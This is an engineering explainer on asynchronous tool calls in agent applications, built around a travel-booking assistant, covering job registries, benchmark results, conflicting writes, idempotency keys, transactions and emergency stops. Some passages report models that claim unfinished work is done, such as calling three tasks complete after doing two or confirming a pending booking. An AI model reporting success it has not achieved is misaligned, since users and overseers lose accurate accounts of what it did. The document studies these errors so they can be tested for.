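A result can come too late to use. The airline may hold the group fare for only 24 hours, and its server may delete the task soon after finishing it. OpenAI keeps stored responses for 30 days, after which the application can't continue from a response ID and has to resend the conversation from its own copy. A developer should therefore give every job a deadline and include in each result the time when the information was correct. If a job misses its deadline, the application should return a result that explains this, as OpenAI recommends for unanswered questions. The model can then request a new fare or tell the traveller that the airline hasn't replied.

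OpenAI's Paris demonstration stores the job and its call ID in the program's memory. If the program crashes, both are lost, but the conversation stored at OpenAI still has an open call that will never get a result. An application with long jobs needs a registry in a database, with the latest response ID for each conversation. It should save each job's row before starting the job, because otherwise a crash or a very quick webhook could leave it with a result that matches no row.

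After a restart, the application goes through the unfinished rows. If a job runs at an outside service, the application checks its status there. If the job was a thread in the crashed program, it is gone. The application can rerun a search, but a booking might have gone through before the crash.

A crash just after the application sends a result to the model is awkward to handle, because the application may not know whether the request arrived and may have lost the new response's ID. It can resend the result, continuing from the last response it saved, where the call is still open. The model then writes a replacement reply, which uses extra tokens. The traveller may already have seen part of the first reply, and any tool calls in it may have started jobs, so the application also has to check the registry for those jobs.

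| State of the job | What the application must do |
|---|---|
| Registered | Start the job and save its identifier |
| Running | Poll or listen for a webhook, and watch the deadline |
| Waiting for the user | Keep the call open, then return the answer or an explicit result that there was none |
| Finished but not delivered | Save the result and send it on the original call ID once the current response ends, before the status of any wait |
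| Failed | Return the error on the original call ID, then update any wait that names the job |
| Expired | Stop polling and return a result that says no answer came in time |
| Cancelled | Record who cancelled it, tell the model if the call is still open, and check whether the job really stopped |
| Unknown after a crash | Ask the service for the status, and don't repeat a side effect until the answer is clear |
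| Delivered | Keep the row so that the handle stays taken, and ignore repeated webhooks |

A developer can test this by killing the application in each of these states and checking that the traveller still gets one answer about the group fare.

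## Testing whether a model copes with results that have not arrived

An application with a perfect registry can still serve the traveller badly if the model makes mistakes while results are pending. Ordinary tests rarely reveal these mistakes because their tools return results immediately. A useful test slows the tools down and records when the model wrote each call, when the job ended and when the result entered the model's context. The last time matters most because the model can't use a result that is still in the application's queue.

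### Seven errors and how they show in a log

| Error | What the log shows | Example from the Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing too early | A call comes before the delivery of a result it depends on | The model searches for hotels before it knows the arrival date |
| Inventing the result | A call or message contains a value that appears in no user message or delivered result | The model quotes a fare of 89 euros during the flight search |
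| Repeating a call | Two calls match except for their handles, and the first job is still running | The model starts a second search for the same flights |
| Forgetting a task | The run ends with no call or text for part of the request | The traveller never gets a packing list |
| Mixing up tools | A call has one task's handle but another task's tool or arguments | A weather lookup carries the hotel search's handle |
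| Waiting needlessly | The model waits or ends its response when it could have done another step | The model waits for fares before starting the packing list |
| Reporting unfinished work as done | A message claims success while the registry lists the job as running | The model confirms a hotel booking that is still in progress |

Software can find repeated calls by comparing their arguments. Invented values are harder to detect. A program can flag every value in a call that does not appear in the context, but some of these are legitimate, such as the airport code LIS, which a model can supply without looking it up. A test that scores only the final answer will also miss an invented value that happens to be correct.

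One log in *AsyncTool* shows two of these errors in a single call. The model had to find a company's ticker symbol, check the share price and buy 20 shares. It requested the symbol and then, without waiting for the result, requested the price of "ATGL", but the real symbol was "ALPH". In another log, the model worked through two of its three tasks and reported all three complete without starting the third.

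Models sometimes call tools even when they already have the results. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) describes a voice agent that runs likely lookups while the user is speaking and puts the results in the prompt. Its small model still issued tool calls in 13 per cent of cases, though some of these may have been for new information. The software checks each call against the stored results before running it. *Heartbeat Thinking* (2026) uses a prompt instruction not to repeat a pending or completed call with the same arguments. A developer can test such an instruction by counting identical calls with and without it.

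### Several tasks with late results

*AsyncTool* uses 358 tasks from BFCL and a similar benchmark, NESTFUL. The tasks involve 12 kinds of tools, including file handling, share trading and travel planning. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the tasks so that later calls depended on earlier ones, and people corrected the results. *AsyncTool* then combines the tasks into 712 tests, 252 with two tasks and 460 with three.

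The model receives all the tasks in a test at once and makes one call per turn. The software replies that the function is still running. In the printed examples, the result arrives after the model's next call, so the delay is one turn no matter how many seconds the model takes. The model can use that turn to work on another task.

The benchmark scores models at three levels. At the step level, it compares tool names and arguments with a reference using F1, a score that falls when there are missing or extra items. A task counts as correct if the model made all the reference calls and left the files, orders and other data in the right state. A test counts as correct only if every task in it is correct. The table gives the results for 6 of the 19 models.

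| Model | Tool names (F1) | Arguments (F1) | Single tasks | Whole tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.2 | 84.1 | 67.1% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1 | 78.3 | 62.1% | 32.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.9 | 82.3 | 61.4% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 92.2 | 80.1 | 60.7% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 86.1 | 75.3 | 56.2% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 43.7 | 12.5% | 1.3% |

GPT-4.1 nearly always chose the right tool but failed most whole tests, because small chances of error add up across calls and tasks. If it had an independent 67.1 per cent chance of completing each task, it would pass 45 per cent of the two-task tests and 30 per cent of the three-task tests, or about 36 per cent of this mix of tests, which is close to its actual score. Within a task, if each call had an 84 per cent chance of correct arguments, three calls would all be correct only 59 per cent of the time.

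These models, from 2025 or earlier, predate those with native support for asynchronous calls, so their scores are a poor guide to how GPT-6 Astra would do.

### How much of the loss comes from the delay

A low score on whole tests doesn't show that delayed results caused the failures, since errors multiply without delay too. Separate scores in the appendix of *AsyncTool* show that moving from two tasks to three lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 42.1 to 27.2 and that of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 20.6 to 5.2. Elsewhere, the paper reports these drops as 42.56 to 32.44 for Gemini and 27.91 to 10.67 for Qwen, but the lower figure in each pair is the model's score on all 712 tests, including those with two tasks.

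The higher figures probably come from runs without a delay. Gemini's 42.56 per cent matches 303 passes out of 712, and no whole number of passes out of 252 would give it. But no whole number of passes out of either total gives Qwen's 27.91 per cent, so this explanation is a guess.

The appendix also gives results without a delay for four open models. Combining the scores for two and three tasks gives a cleaner comparison:

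| Model | No delay | Main setting, with delay |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.7% | 31.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 15.9% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.9% | 5.3% |

Because of the delay, the best of these models lost about a fifth of its successes and the others lost more than half. Including one successful run in the prompt as an example recovered part of the loss, raising Qwen2.5-72B from 31.0 to 34.6 per cent.

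The length of the delay also changes which model comes first:

| Delay | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Qwen-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 turn, at random | 34.6% | 35.3% | 35.5% | 34.4% |
| Main setting | 38.1% | 32.4% | 31.7% | 25.6% |
| 1 or 2 turns, at random | 29.5% | 29.4% | 28.8% | 30.2% |
| 2 turns | 26.4% | 25.7% | 26.5% | 30.8% |

GPT-4.1 leads only in the main setting, where Qwen-Max trails it by 12 points. Qwen-Max leads with the longer delays, so a developer shouldn't choose a model based on results at a single delay.

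Some of the loss may come from the test itself. The printed prompt tells the model to call one function per turn or declare that everything is complete, and gives it no way to wait. With two tasks and a delay of two turns, the model has nothing useful to call on its third turn. A real application could offer a wait tool.

The benchmark is also lenient in two ways. The scores for whole tests ignore extra calls that change nothing, so a model can repeat a search without penalty. In the printed example of a correct run, the model declares all its work complete while the share purchase is still pending, which should count as a failure.

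### Newer models and results from subagents

*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine mostly newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra but not GPT-6 Astra. A main agent gave parts of each task to subagents, which were copies of the same model with their own workspaces. A subagent is much like a slow tool to the main agent, except that its report may be wrong. The findings therefore apply only partly to plain tool calls.

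Each of the nine models attempted 200 tasks three times under each of two conditions. In one, the subagents' results arrived one by one while the main agent worked. In the other, they all arrived together at the end. The subagents ran concurrently in both. Average success was 26.0 per cent when results arrived one by one and 29.7 per cent when they arrived together. Every model did worse when results arrived one by one, by between 1 and 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, scored 38.2 per cent, compared with 42.3 per cent when results arrived together. The subagents' work varied between runs, so the difference for any one model means little, but a drop across all nine is unlikely to be due to chance.

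In one task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a subagent still held a set of plans the task required, so the run ended without them. An application could prevent this by checking its registry before accepting a final answer. In another task, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.5 opened a damaged database before any report had arrived and filled in records based on assumptions. Both solved the same task when the reports arrived together.

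Zeng and colleagues also scored how the main agent handled one result in each task, based on what the agent had to change, keep, avoid and recheck. In a shopping task, for example, an older offer arrives after the agent has saved an agreement for $42, and the agent has to keep the agreement. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average, 45.1 out of 100. Scripted solutions scored above 96 on the same events, so the requirements were achievable.

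Average scores were lowest for duplicate reports (8.6) and failed subagents (12.2). A run that ended before the result arrived scored zero, so these averages don't show how often a model mishandled a duplicate it had received. Telling the main agent to rebuild its plan after every result added only about 3 points for the three models tested and required 7.5 to 10.2 per cent more model calls.

### When the clock keeps running

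A test that measures time in turns gives a model unlimited time to think. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the clock running while the model generates text. Its agents work on a simulated phone with 12 apps. In one task, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab and must order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes.

GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42.1 per cent, but got none of the time-sensitive tasks right. When Froger and colleagues removed the time the model spent generating text, its score on these tasks rose to 34.4 per cent, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1 to 26.7 per cent. This shows that a model can make the right decision too late to be useful. However, these are 2025 models, and the agent made one call at a time, so the benchmark tests a changing environment more than asynchronous calling.

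*τ-Voice* (2026) tests voice agents that listen and speak at the same time while making tool calls against databases, and lets the tester configure turn-taking. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) combines multi-step tool use with real human speech, including hesitations and corrections. A developer could combine these ideas by having a recorded caller change the travel date 10 seconds into a flight search, or ask "hello?" after 20 seconds of silence.

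### Why futures did not cause the same losses

Feng and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy when AsyncFC gave models futures, which are placeholders for pending results. In *AsyncTool*, however, GPT-4o's score fell from 35.5 to 26.5 per cent as the delay grew. Both studies tested GPT-4o, so a stronger model doesn't explain the difference. Both also used tasks from BFCL.

The design of the tasks is a more likely explanation. In the share-trading example, the model cannot write a valid price request before the symbol arrives, so if it continues too early it has to guess. If it could use a future in place of the symbol, continuing early would save time instead of causing an error. AsyncFC also lets the model wait.

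Combining tasks makes small losses look larger. If a model's success rate on single tasks falls from 70 to 67 per cent, its success rate on three tasks together falls from 34 to 30 per cent. AsyncFC's smaller tests could have missed the loss on single tasks, so the two sets of results don't yet contradict each other. Rerunning the 712 tests with futures and a wait tool would show how much of the loss comes from the interface.

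### A test plan

A team can test its own assistant with simulated tools that return fixed results after a chosen delay. Only the timing or delivery of the results changes between tests.

1. Write about 100 tasks based on real requests. Each should include a step that depends on a tool result and some work that needs no tool. Some should include a simulated booking. Use fares and reference codes that the model can't guess, so that invented ones stand out.
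2. Use the production prompt, tool definitions and wait tool. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes software that answers a slow call with an interim message saying the job is still running. If the application does this, the test should use the same wording.
3. Run every task at least three times under each condition in the table below. With 100 tasks and seven conditions, that makes 2,100 runs.
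4. Run the tasks with ordinary synchronous tools as well, to see whether asynchronous calling is worth having. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) makes this kind of comparison easy by defining its delegation tool in both a blocking and a background version.

| Condition | How to create it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | Return each result at once | Errors that have nothing to do with waiting |
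| Short delay | Return the result while the model still has other work | Needless waiting and steps taken too early |
| Long delay | Return it after the other work has run out | Invented results and repeated calls |
| Random delay | Draw delays from the real tool's logs | Errors that fixed delays don't reveal |
| Out of order | Return hotels before flights, or an old fare after a new one | Mixed-up tasks and outdated information |
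| Failure | Return an error on the original call ID | False success, or repeating work that succeeded |
| No result | Return nothing until the application's deadline | Endless waiting and invented results |

A test that uses random delays should include some very long ones. In one web-browsing workload, *SPORK* (2026) found a median tool delay of 1.19 seconds, but the slowest 5 per cent of calls took at least 70 seconds. *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) reports that a few per cent of calls account for two thirds of tool waiting time. Random delays between 1 and 5 seconds would leave out these slow calls.

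If a test delivers a result after a fixed number of seconds, a fast model and a slow model can receive it at different points in their work. For some tests, tying delivery to the model's progress works better, as Zeng and colleagues did. The software could hold the forecast until the model finishes the packing list, then check whether the model adds an umbrella and leaves the rest of the list alone. A maximum holding time stops the run from hanging if the model never finishes the list.

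For each run, the team should record:

- whether the whole task succeeded, and how often each of the seven errors occurred;
- the total time in seconds, including the model's writing time, and how long the model waited when it had other work to do;
- the number of calls and tokens;
- what the model changed, kept and rechecked after a late result.

Code can check most actions that change something, such as bookings and messages. Froger and colleagues compared two automatic checkers with human labels on 450 runs. A checker that combined fixed rules with a model's judgement agreed with the labels 98 per cent of the time, while a model alone agreed 72 per cent.

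The team should compare conditions task by task, counting a task as passed if at least two of its three runs succeed. If 15 tasks pass only without a delay and 5 pass only with one, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4 per cent of the time. Measuring rare errors takes more runs. Even 300 independent runs without a false booking confirmation are compatible with a true rate of about 1 per cent, and three runs of the same task are not fully independent.

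The team can use the pattern of errors to decide what to fix. If the model invents fares only during long delays, the team should first try a clearer pending message or a better description of the wait tool. If it confuses tasks only when results arrive out of order, the handles or result labels may be unclear. If it ever confirms a booking before the hotel does, the booking tool should be synchronous, even if the model's average score is high.

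## Preventing conflicts, duplicates and half-finished work

A synchronous booking tool stops the model from confirming too early. It also keeps actions in order, because the model can't choose the next action until it has the result of the last. If the traveller extends a hotel stay and then asks for a different bed, the second change applies to the extended booking. Asynchronous calling doesn't guarantee this order unless the application enforces it.

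Parallel calls had already weakened the guarantee. Feng and colleagues point out that some providers encourage developers to run parallel calls at the same time but don't specify what happens if the calls interfere or only some succeed. Other providers only imply an order through their sample code.

### Three ways to spoil a booking

Suppose the traveller has a hotel booking for three nights with a double bed. They ask for a fourth night and, a moment later, for twin beds. The assistant starts two jobs, and each one reads the booking, changes one detail and writes the whole booking back. The first job saves four nights and a double bed. The second, which read the booking before the first saved its change, saves three nights and twin beds. Both jobs report success, but the booking no longer includes the fourth night.

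Retrying after a timeout can cause a double booking. The application sends a booking request to the hotel, gets no reply for 10 seconds and tries again. If the hotel made the first booking but its reply got lost, the traveller now has two rooms. This can happen with synchronous calls too, but with background jobs the model is more likely to request the booking again while the application is still retrying the first request.

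The assistant can also act on old information. For example, a flight search may find a free seat that another customer buys while the model is comparing hotels. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because the seat was free when the assistant checked but not when it tried to book. Synchronous agents have this problem too, since a model needs time to decide. Asynchronous calling can lengthen the delay between checking and booking, because a result may wait in a queue or sit in the context while the model does other work.

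### Declaring what each tool touches

Feng and colleagues' AsyncFC has a scheduler that can prevent the lost fourth night. The developer declares which data each tool reads and writes, using paths that work like folders:

| Tool | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| `search_flights` | `/flights` | Nothing |
| `search_hotels` | `/hotels` | Nothing |
| `change_booking(id)` | `/bookings/{id}` | `/bookings/{id}` |
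| `cancel_trip` | `/bookings` and everything under it | `/bookings` and everything under it |

The scheduler then handles each call as follows:

1. It puts the call in a queue, in the order the model wrote it, and the model receives a future and carries on.
2. When the call reaches the front, the scheduler fills in its paths, for example `/bookings/H-2207`. If the booking number is itself still pending, the call waits, and so does everything behind it.
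3. The scheduler compares these paths with those of earlier calls that haven't finished. If the paths overlap and at least one of the calls writes, the new call waits for the earlier one.
4. Otherwise the call can start, once any other values it needs have arrived. When it ends, the scheduler releases its paths, and calls that were waiting for them can go ahead.

The request for twin beds therefore waits for the extra-night request to finish, while the flight and hotel searches run in parallel. AsyncFC assumes that a tool without a declaration reads and writes everything, so it runs that tool alone. This default is slower, but the developer can start with no declarations and add them for the slow tools first.

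Tools can conflict if their declarations leave out a resource they share. For example, a flight-booking tool and a hotel-booking tool make separate bookings but may spend from the same budget. If that budget is 600 euros, each tool might find the full 600 available and spend 400 of it, for a total of 800. The budget needs its own path, which both tools declare that they read and write.

Language models can draft the declarations but overlook some conflicts. Feng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 label the tools in a benchmark and compared the results with human labels for 1,812 pairs of functions. The model missed a conflict in 3.8 per cent of all pairs, or about one in five of the pairs that had one. With the model's labels, the agent was as accurate on the benchmark as with parallel calling, perhaps because few tasks depended on the missing conflicts. A person should still review the declaration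 of every tool that writes.

### The gap between check and use

The scheduler controls only the calls that pass through it, so it can't stop the hotel's staff, another agent or the traveller on their own phone from changing the booking in the meantime.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of this gap in tool-using agents. It examined 66 tasks involving banking, travel, messaging and office work. In 56 of them, a later step relied on something an earlier step had read, which made a failure possible but doesn't show how often failures happen. In runs with GPT-4o, 12 per cent contained a vulnerable sequence, and three remedies together reduced this to 8 per cent, or from about eight runs to five.

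Two of those remedies achieved little. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans cut the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor detected only 14 per cent of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's own plans. The most useful remedy combined the check and the action into one tool, so the model no longer had to read the first result before requesting the second step. With all three remedies in place, the average gap between check and action fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

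*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents that operate a web browser. In one task, the agent was supposed to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent looked at the page. All ten agents failed this test. Agents that identified buttons through the page's code coped better with pop-ups and moving layouts than those that clicked at screen coordinates, but they did no better when the price changed.

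Jiang and colleagues added a monitor to one of the agents. It recorded changes to the page while the model was deciding, and if it found any just before the click, it cancelled the action and alerted the user. This prevented the failure in all 14 test cases, each run ten times, while a warning in the prompt made no difference. A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the last check and the click. The monitor also reacts to many kinds of change, so a refreshed advertisement can stop a harmless purchase. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, lists only these two studies of the problem.

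When the assistant calls a hotel's interface directly, the hotel can close the gap completely by checking a condition at the moment of writing. Each booking has a version number that goes up with every change, and the application sends the number it last read:

```json
{
  "booking": "H-2207",
  "if_version": 7,
  "change": { "nights": 4 }
}
```

The hotel's system compares the versions and saves the change in a single step. If someone has already changed the booking to version 8, the system rejects the new change, and the application rereads the booking before deciding what to do. This check would also have prevented the loss of the fourth night, because the second job would have sent an outdated version number.

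For a new flight booking, the condition could be a maximum price. It should reflect what the traveller cares about, so a fare that rises from 94 euros to 140 may be a reason to refuse the booking, but one that falls to 90 is not. If the airline doesn't offer such a condition, the application can place a temporary hold on the seat. If holds aren't available either, one tool can read the fare and book at once in ordinary code, without returning to the model in between. The fare could still change in the brief time between those two steps, so the application should compare the price on the confirmation with the one the traveller accepted.

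### Retrying without booking twice

After a booking request times out, an agent can check whether the booking exists as a precaution before trying again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) shows when this works and when it fails. The study ran nine recent models through 25,930 episodes with six simulated services for jobs such as billing, email and publishing posts. A program counted every action that took effect, and a second charge was recorded as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it.

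When only the reply was lost, the strongest models repeated the action in 0.5 per cent of episodes, because they first checked whether it had been done. Weaker models repeated it in 18 per cent. When the first request was still on its way, even the strongest models caused duplicates in 56 per cent of episodes, because they checked, found nothing and sent the request again before the first one arrived.

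An idempotency key solves this problem. The application attaches the same label to every attempt at a booking, and the hotel acts on each label only once. The table follows a three-night booking for 354 euros with and without a key:

| Time | Without a key | With the key `trip_81_hotel` |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The application sends the booking request, which gets stuck on the way | The same, with the key |
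| 10 s | The application stops waiting | The same |
| 12 s | It looks for the booking and finds none | The same |
| 13 s | It sends the request again | It sends the request again with the same key |
| 15 s | The hotel confirms a room and charges 354 euros | The hotel confirms a room, charges 354 euros and saves the key |
| 90 s | The first request arrives, and the hotel books a second room | The first request arrives, and the hotel finds the key and returns the existing booking |
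| Total charge | 708 euros | 354 euros |

Li proves that checking alone can't close this gap. Suppose the assistant always completes a booking within time T when the first request has died. It must therefore send a second request by then. Now suppose the first request is merely slow and takes effect after a delay

$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

where λ is how far the hotel's list of bookings lags behind. Until the second request goes out, the assistant receives exactly the same information in both cases, so it sends that request in both and ends up with two rooms.

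Waiting before the check works if the hotel guarantees a maximum delay. If it promises to finish or drop every request within two minutes and its list lags by three minutes, the application can check after five minutes. Few services publish such a limit. In Li's tests with unpredictable delays of up to two hours, even waiting an hour per episode prevented fewer duplicates than using keys did.

When Li changed the simulated services so that every action accepted a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 per cent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the key on the first attempt or changed it on the retry. An application can avoid both mistakes by attaching the keys itself, and when software did this, agents completed 99 per cent of tasks without a duplicate.

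The model's call ID is unsuitable as the key, because if the model asks for the same booking again, the new call has a new ID. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) calculate the key from the agent, the action, its details and the current time period. If a period lasts an hour, a booking at 10:59 and its retry at 11:01 would get different keys unless the application saved the first one. Bookings for two identical rooms, both of which the traveller wants, could also get the same key. It is safer to create a key when the traveller settles on a particular booking, save it in the registry and use it for every attempt.

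If the traveller then decides on four nights, the application should find out what happened to the first request before sending the change under a new key. Li's simulated billing service follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, so it returns an error when a key is reused with different details. This prevents the service from treating a changed order as a retry.

Some interfaces don't require the key. According to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), the checkout protocol ACP requires keys in its ordinary web interface but not in its version for the Model Context Protocol. In that version, repeating a request without a key can repeat both the payment and the order.

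Without keys, the application should check whether the booking exists before retrying, and it should allow for the possibility that it can't tell. The check has to cover the details, because a booking may exist but have the wrong dates. Mansoor and colleagues built a tool wrapper that waits, looks for the intended result and retries only if the result is definitely missing. In tests on two tasks with a small Gemini model, the wrapper reduced duplicates. The comparison favored the wrapper, because the other agent had instructions to retry without checking.

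The wrapper's published procedure reports a failure when it runs out of attempts, even if it hasn't determined whether the action happened. A travel assistant that did this might tell the traveller to book elsewhere while the first booking was still being processed. When the outcome is undetermined, the procedure should report it as unknown.

Automatic retries are another danger. In Li's tests, software that silently repeated failed requests cut the share of tasks completed without duplicates from 72 to 50 per cent. Many network libraries can do this, so developers should turn the feature off for actions that lack keys. They also can't rely on the model to notice duplicates, because in 90 per cent of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

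### Undoing half a trip

Idempotency keys don't help if the hotel booking succeeds and the flight booking fails. The application then has to offset the hotel booking with a compensating action, such as a cancellation or a refund. The hotel may still keep a fee, and the refund may take days to arrive. The refund also needs its own key, or a retry could issue it twice.

The order of bookings can limit the damage. If the hotel allows free cancellation and the flight is non-refundable, the assistant should book the hotel first. If the flight booking then fails, cancelling the hotel costs nothing.

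Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe software that manages this for agents by grouping actions into transactions, sets of actions that should succeed or fail together. Reversible actions, such as a refundable booking, run immediately. Actions that nobody can undo, such as a confirmation email, wait until the end, and the agent receives a notice that they are queued. The software settles a transaction in this order:

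1. It waits until every job in the transaction has returned or been cancelled, then closes the transaction to further actions.
2. It waits for earlier transactions that use the same data to finish.
3. It checks whether any data the agent read has since changed. If so, it undoes the transaction and tries again.
4. It runs any extra check the developer has added, such as a comparison with the budget.
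5. It sends the email and accepts the bookings as final.

If a step fails, the software discards the email and undoes the bookings in reverse order, so it cancels the hotel only after cancelling anything that depends on it.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared Atomix with their own implementations of simpler methods in three tests. The first used online shopping tasks in which each tool call had a 30 per cent chance of an injected fault. The second counted emails sent even though the agent's work had been abandoned. The third combined faults with several agents changing the same orders.

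| Method | Shopping tasks completed cleanly | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 | Combined test completed cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 | 65% |
| Reserve first, confirm later | 3% | 0 | 63% |
| Version check and retry | 7% | Not listed | 62% |
| Restore a saved state and repeat | 53% | 200 | 25% |
| Compensation only | 7% | 400 | 24% |
| No protection | 0% | 500 | 17% |

The clearest lesson, from the email results, is that an application has to hold an email back because it can't cancel one after sending it, as it can a hotel booking. The other results are less decisive. Atomix beat the saved-state method by one task out of 30 on the shopping tasks, and its lead over version checks and over reserving first was not statistically significant in the combined test. A small travel assistant with few simultaneous changes may need only version checks, keys and a queue for emails.

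Atomix also depends on correct labels. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the email tool, 300 of the 500 wrong emails went out. Atomix can't guarantee that two irreversible actions both succeed. If the trip needs two non-refundable tickets and the second purchase fails, the traveller is left with the first. The prototype runs as a single process, and Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim that it prevents every duplicate after a crash.

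Transactions can also be too large. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats an agent's whole task as one transaction, and *Cordon* (2026) holds back external effects until the whole task passes its checks. This would work for a quick booking, but if an airline needs three hours to price a group fare, the hotel might sell its last rooms in the meantime. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend smaller transactions, usually covering one phase of the agent's work. The assistant could complete the refundable hotel booking first and treat the flight as a separate transaction, with a reminder to cancel the hotel if the flight booking fails.

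Developers will find few ready-made systems that can roll back changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found a way to do this in only 27 of 435 works.

### When a job fails

If a job fails, AsyncFC cancels every later call that depends on it and leaves the others alone. Suppose the flight search fails while a hotel search is waiting for the arrival date. AsyncFC cancels the hotel search but lets the weather lookup finish. It then reports to the model which call failed and which it cancelled as a result, because nothing was wrong with the hotel search and the model should look for another flight before it searches for hotels again.

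This rule covers calls that need data from another call, but not calls that are useful only if another call succeeds. If the traveller has fixed dates, the hotel booking needs no data from the flight booking, so AsyncFC would let it continue after the flight booking failed, even though the traveller has no use for a room in Lisbon without a way to get there. The developer has to record that the two bookings belong together, for example by putting them in one transaction.

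AsyncFC's messages also leave out a case that matters for bookings, a timeout with an unknown outcome. If the application reported this as a failure, the model might book another flight. The application should instead keep the call open while it checks with the airline, and hold any dependent jobs rather than cancel them. If the deadline passes without an answer, it can return a result such as this:

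```json
{
  "status": "unknown",
  "action": "flight booking",
  "instruction": "Do not book again. The application is still checking."
}
```

The instruction alone isn't enough, so the application should also refuse a second flight booking for the same trip until it knows the outcome.

Cancelling a job that is already running may have no effect. Python's thread pool, which OpenAI's weather demonstration uses, can cancel a job only before it starts. Even if the application kills the worker, a request already sent to the hotel can still take effect. Stopping the model does not stop the job, which runs elsewhere. Li's simulator models this by letting requests in transit finish after the agent has ended its work. If a "Stop" button only ends the model's response, a traveller could therefore think they have prevented a booking that is about to go through.

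### The order of an emergency stop

To stop a task fully, the application has to reach every part of the system that can start or finish an action. The order of these steps matters because an early one can make a later one impossible. For example, if the application starts by deleting all its passwords, it can no longer cancel a hotel booking.

1. **Block new jobs.** The application sets a flag that every worker checks before starting a job. The flag must also block queued jobs, automatic retries and jobs that an incoming message would trigger. If the agent has its own sandbox with network access, the application cuts that off at the same time.
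2. **Discard what hasn't left.** Emails and payments still in a queue can go no further.
3. **Stop the model.** The application cancels the current response and holds back new results, because each would prompt another response. By now, any call the model manages to finish can't start a job.
4. **Cancel running jobs.** The application starts with those that are hardest to undo, such as a non-refundable ticket. It records each reply but treats an accepted cancellation as a request until the service confirms the outcome.
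5. **Withdraw the agent's access.** The application cancels the credentials that the agent's tools use and keeps a separate set that can only check, cancel and refund.
6. **Find out what happened.** It looks up every unfinished job at the outside service and checks again later for requests that arrive late. It shouldn't resend a booking with its old key to learn the outcome, because if the first request never arrived, this would make the booking.
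7. **Undo what can be undone.** It works backwards through the confirmed actions and leaves unknown ones until their outcome is clear. A person should decide about costly cancellations, since the traveller may want to keep the hotel.
8. **Report and restart.** The traveller gets a list of what went through, what the application reversed and what is still unknown. The flag stays on until a person removes it.

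The first three steps involve only the developer's own software and can take well under a second. The sixth step may take hours, so the screen should show "stopping" until the application has confirmed what happened to every job. A developer can test the procedure with a simulated hotel that accepts a cancellation and then makes the booking anyway.

### Starting jobs on a guess

Cancellations are an expected part of speculative calling, because the software starts a job before it is clear that anyone wants it and discards the result if it turns out not to be needed. In the voice system by Hooper and colleagues, the agent starts work while the user is still talking.

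Suppose a traveller says, "Find hotels in Lisbon near the river and email the list to Ana, no, to Tom." The hotel search can start at once. The model also writes the email call early, but the software holds it because sending an email has side effects. When the traveller corrects the name, the model replaces the call under the same ID. If the model instead removes a call, the software cancels any calls that depend on it and discards any result that hasn't yet reached the model.

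The software releases the email once the user has finished speaking and the model has finished making corrections. It assumes the corrections are finished when the model pauses or starts a call with a higher ID than any before. The software can misjudge either condition. If the traveller stopped for breath after "Ana" and the software took this for the end of the request, the list could go to the wrong person.

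Hooper and colleagues tested the system on search questions and on tasks for a laptop assistant. They also recorded people giving spontaneous instructions, with hesitations and changes of mind. The table compares ordinary agents with speculative ones:

| Model | Task | Accuracy: ordinary, speculative | Time: ordinary, speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's voice model | Search questions | 71.6%, 71.0% | 4.5 s, 3.6 s |
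| OpenAI's voice model | Laptop assistant | 54.9%, 53.2% | 7.6 s, 4.4 s |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained | Laptop assistant | 65.6%, 62.1% | 4.1 s, 2.5 s |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | Laptop assistant | 66.8%, 65.2% | 5.0 s, 2.5 s |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained | Spontaneous speech | 22.0%, 13.6% | 9.3 s, 14.3 s |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | Spontaneous speech | 19.2%, 15.3% | 5.6 s, 9.3 s |

The gains came from tests on written requests that software had split up to imitate speech. With spontaneous speech, the small models became slower as well as less accurate, partly because they repeated actions. Those timings come from only ten samples, and Hooper and colleagues didn't report results for OpenAI's model on this test. Because hesitations and corrections are normal in conversation, a developer should test with recordings of real users before relying on the speedups.

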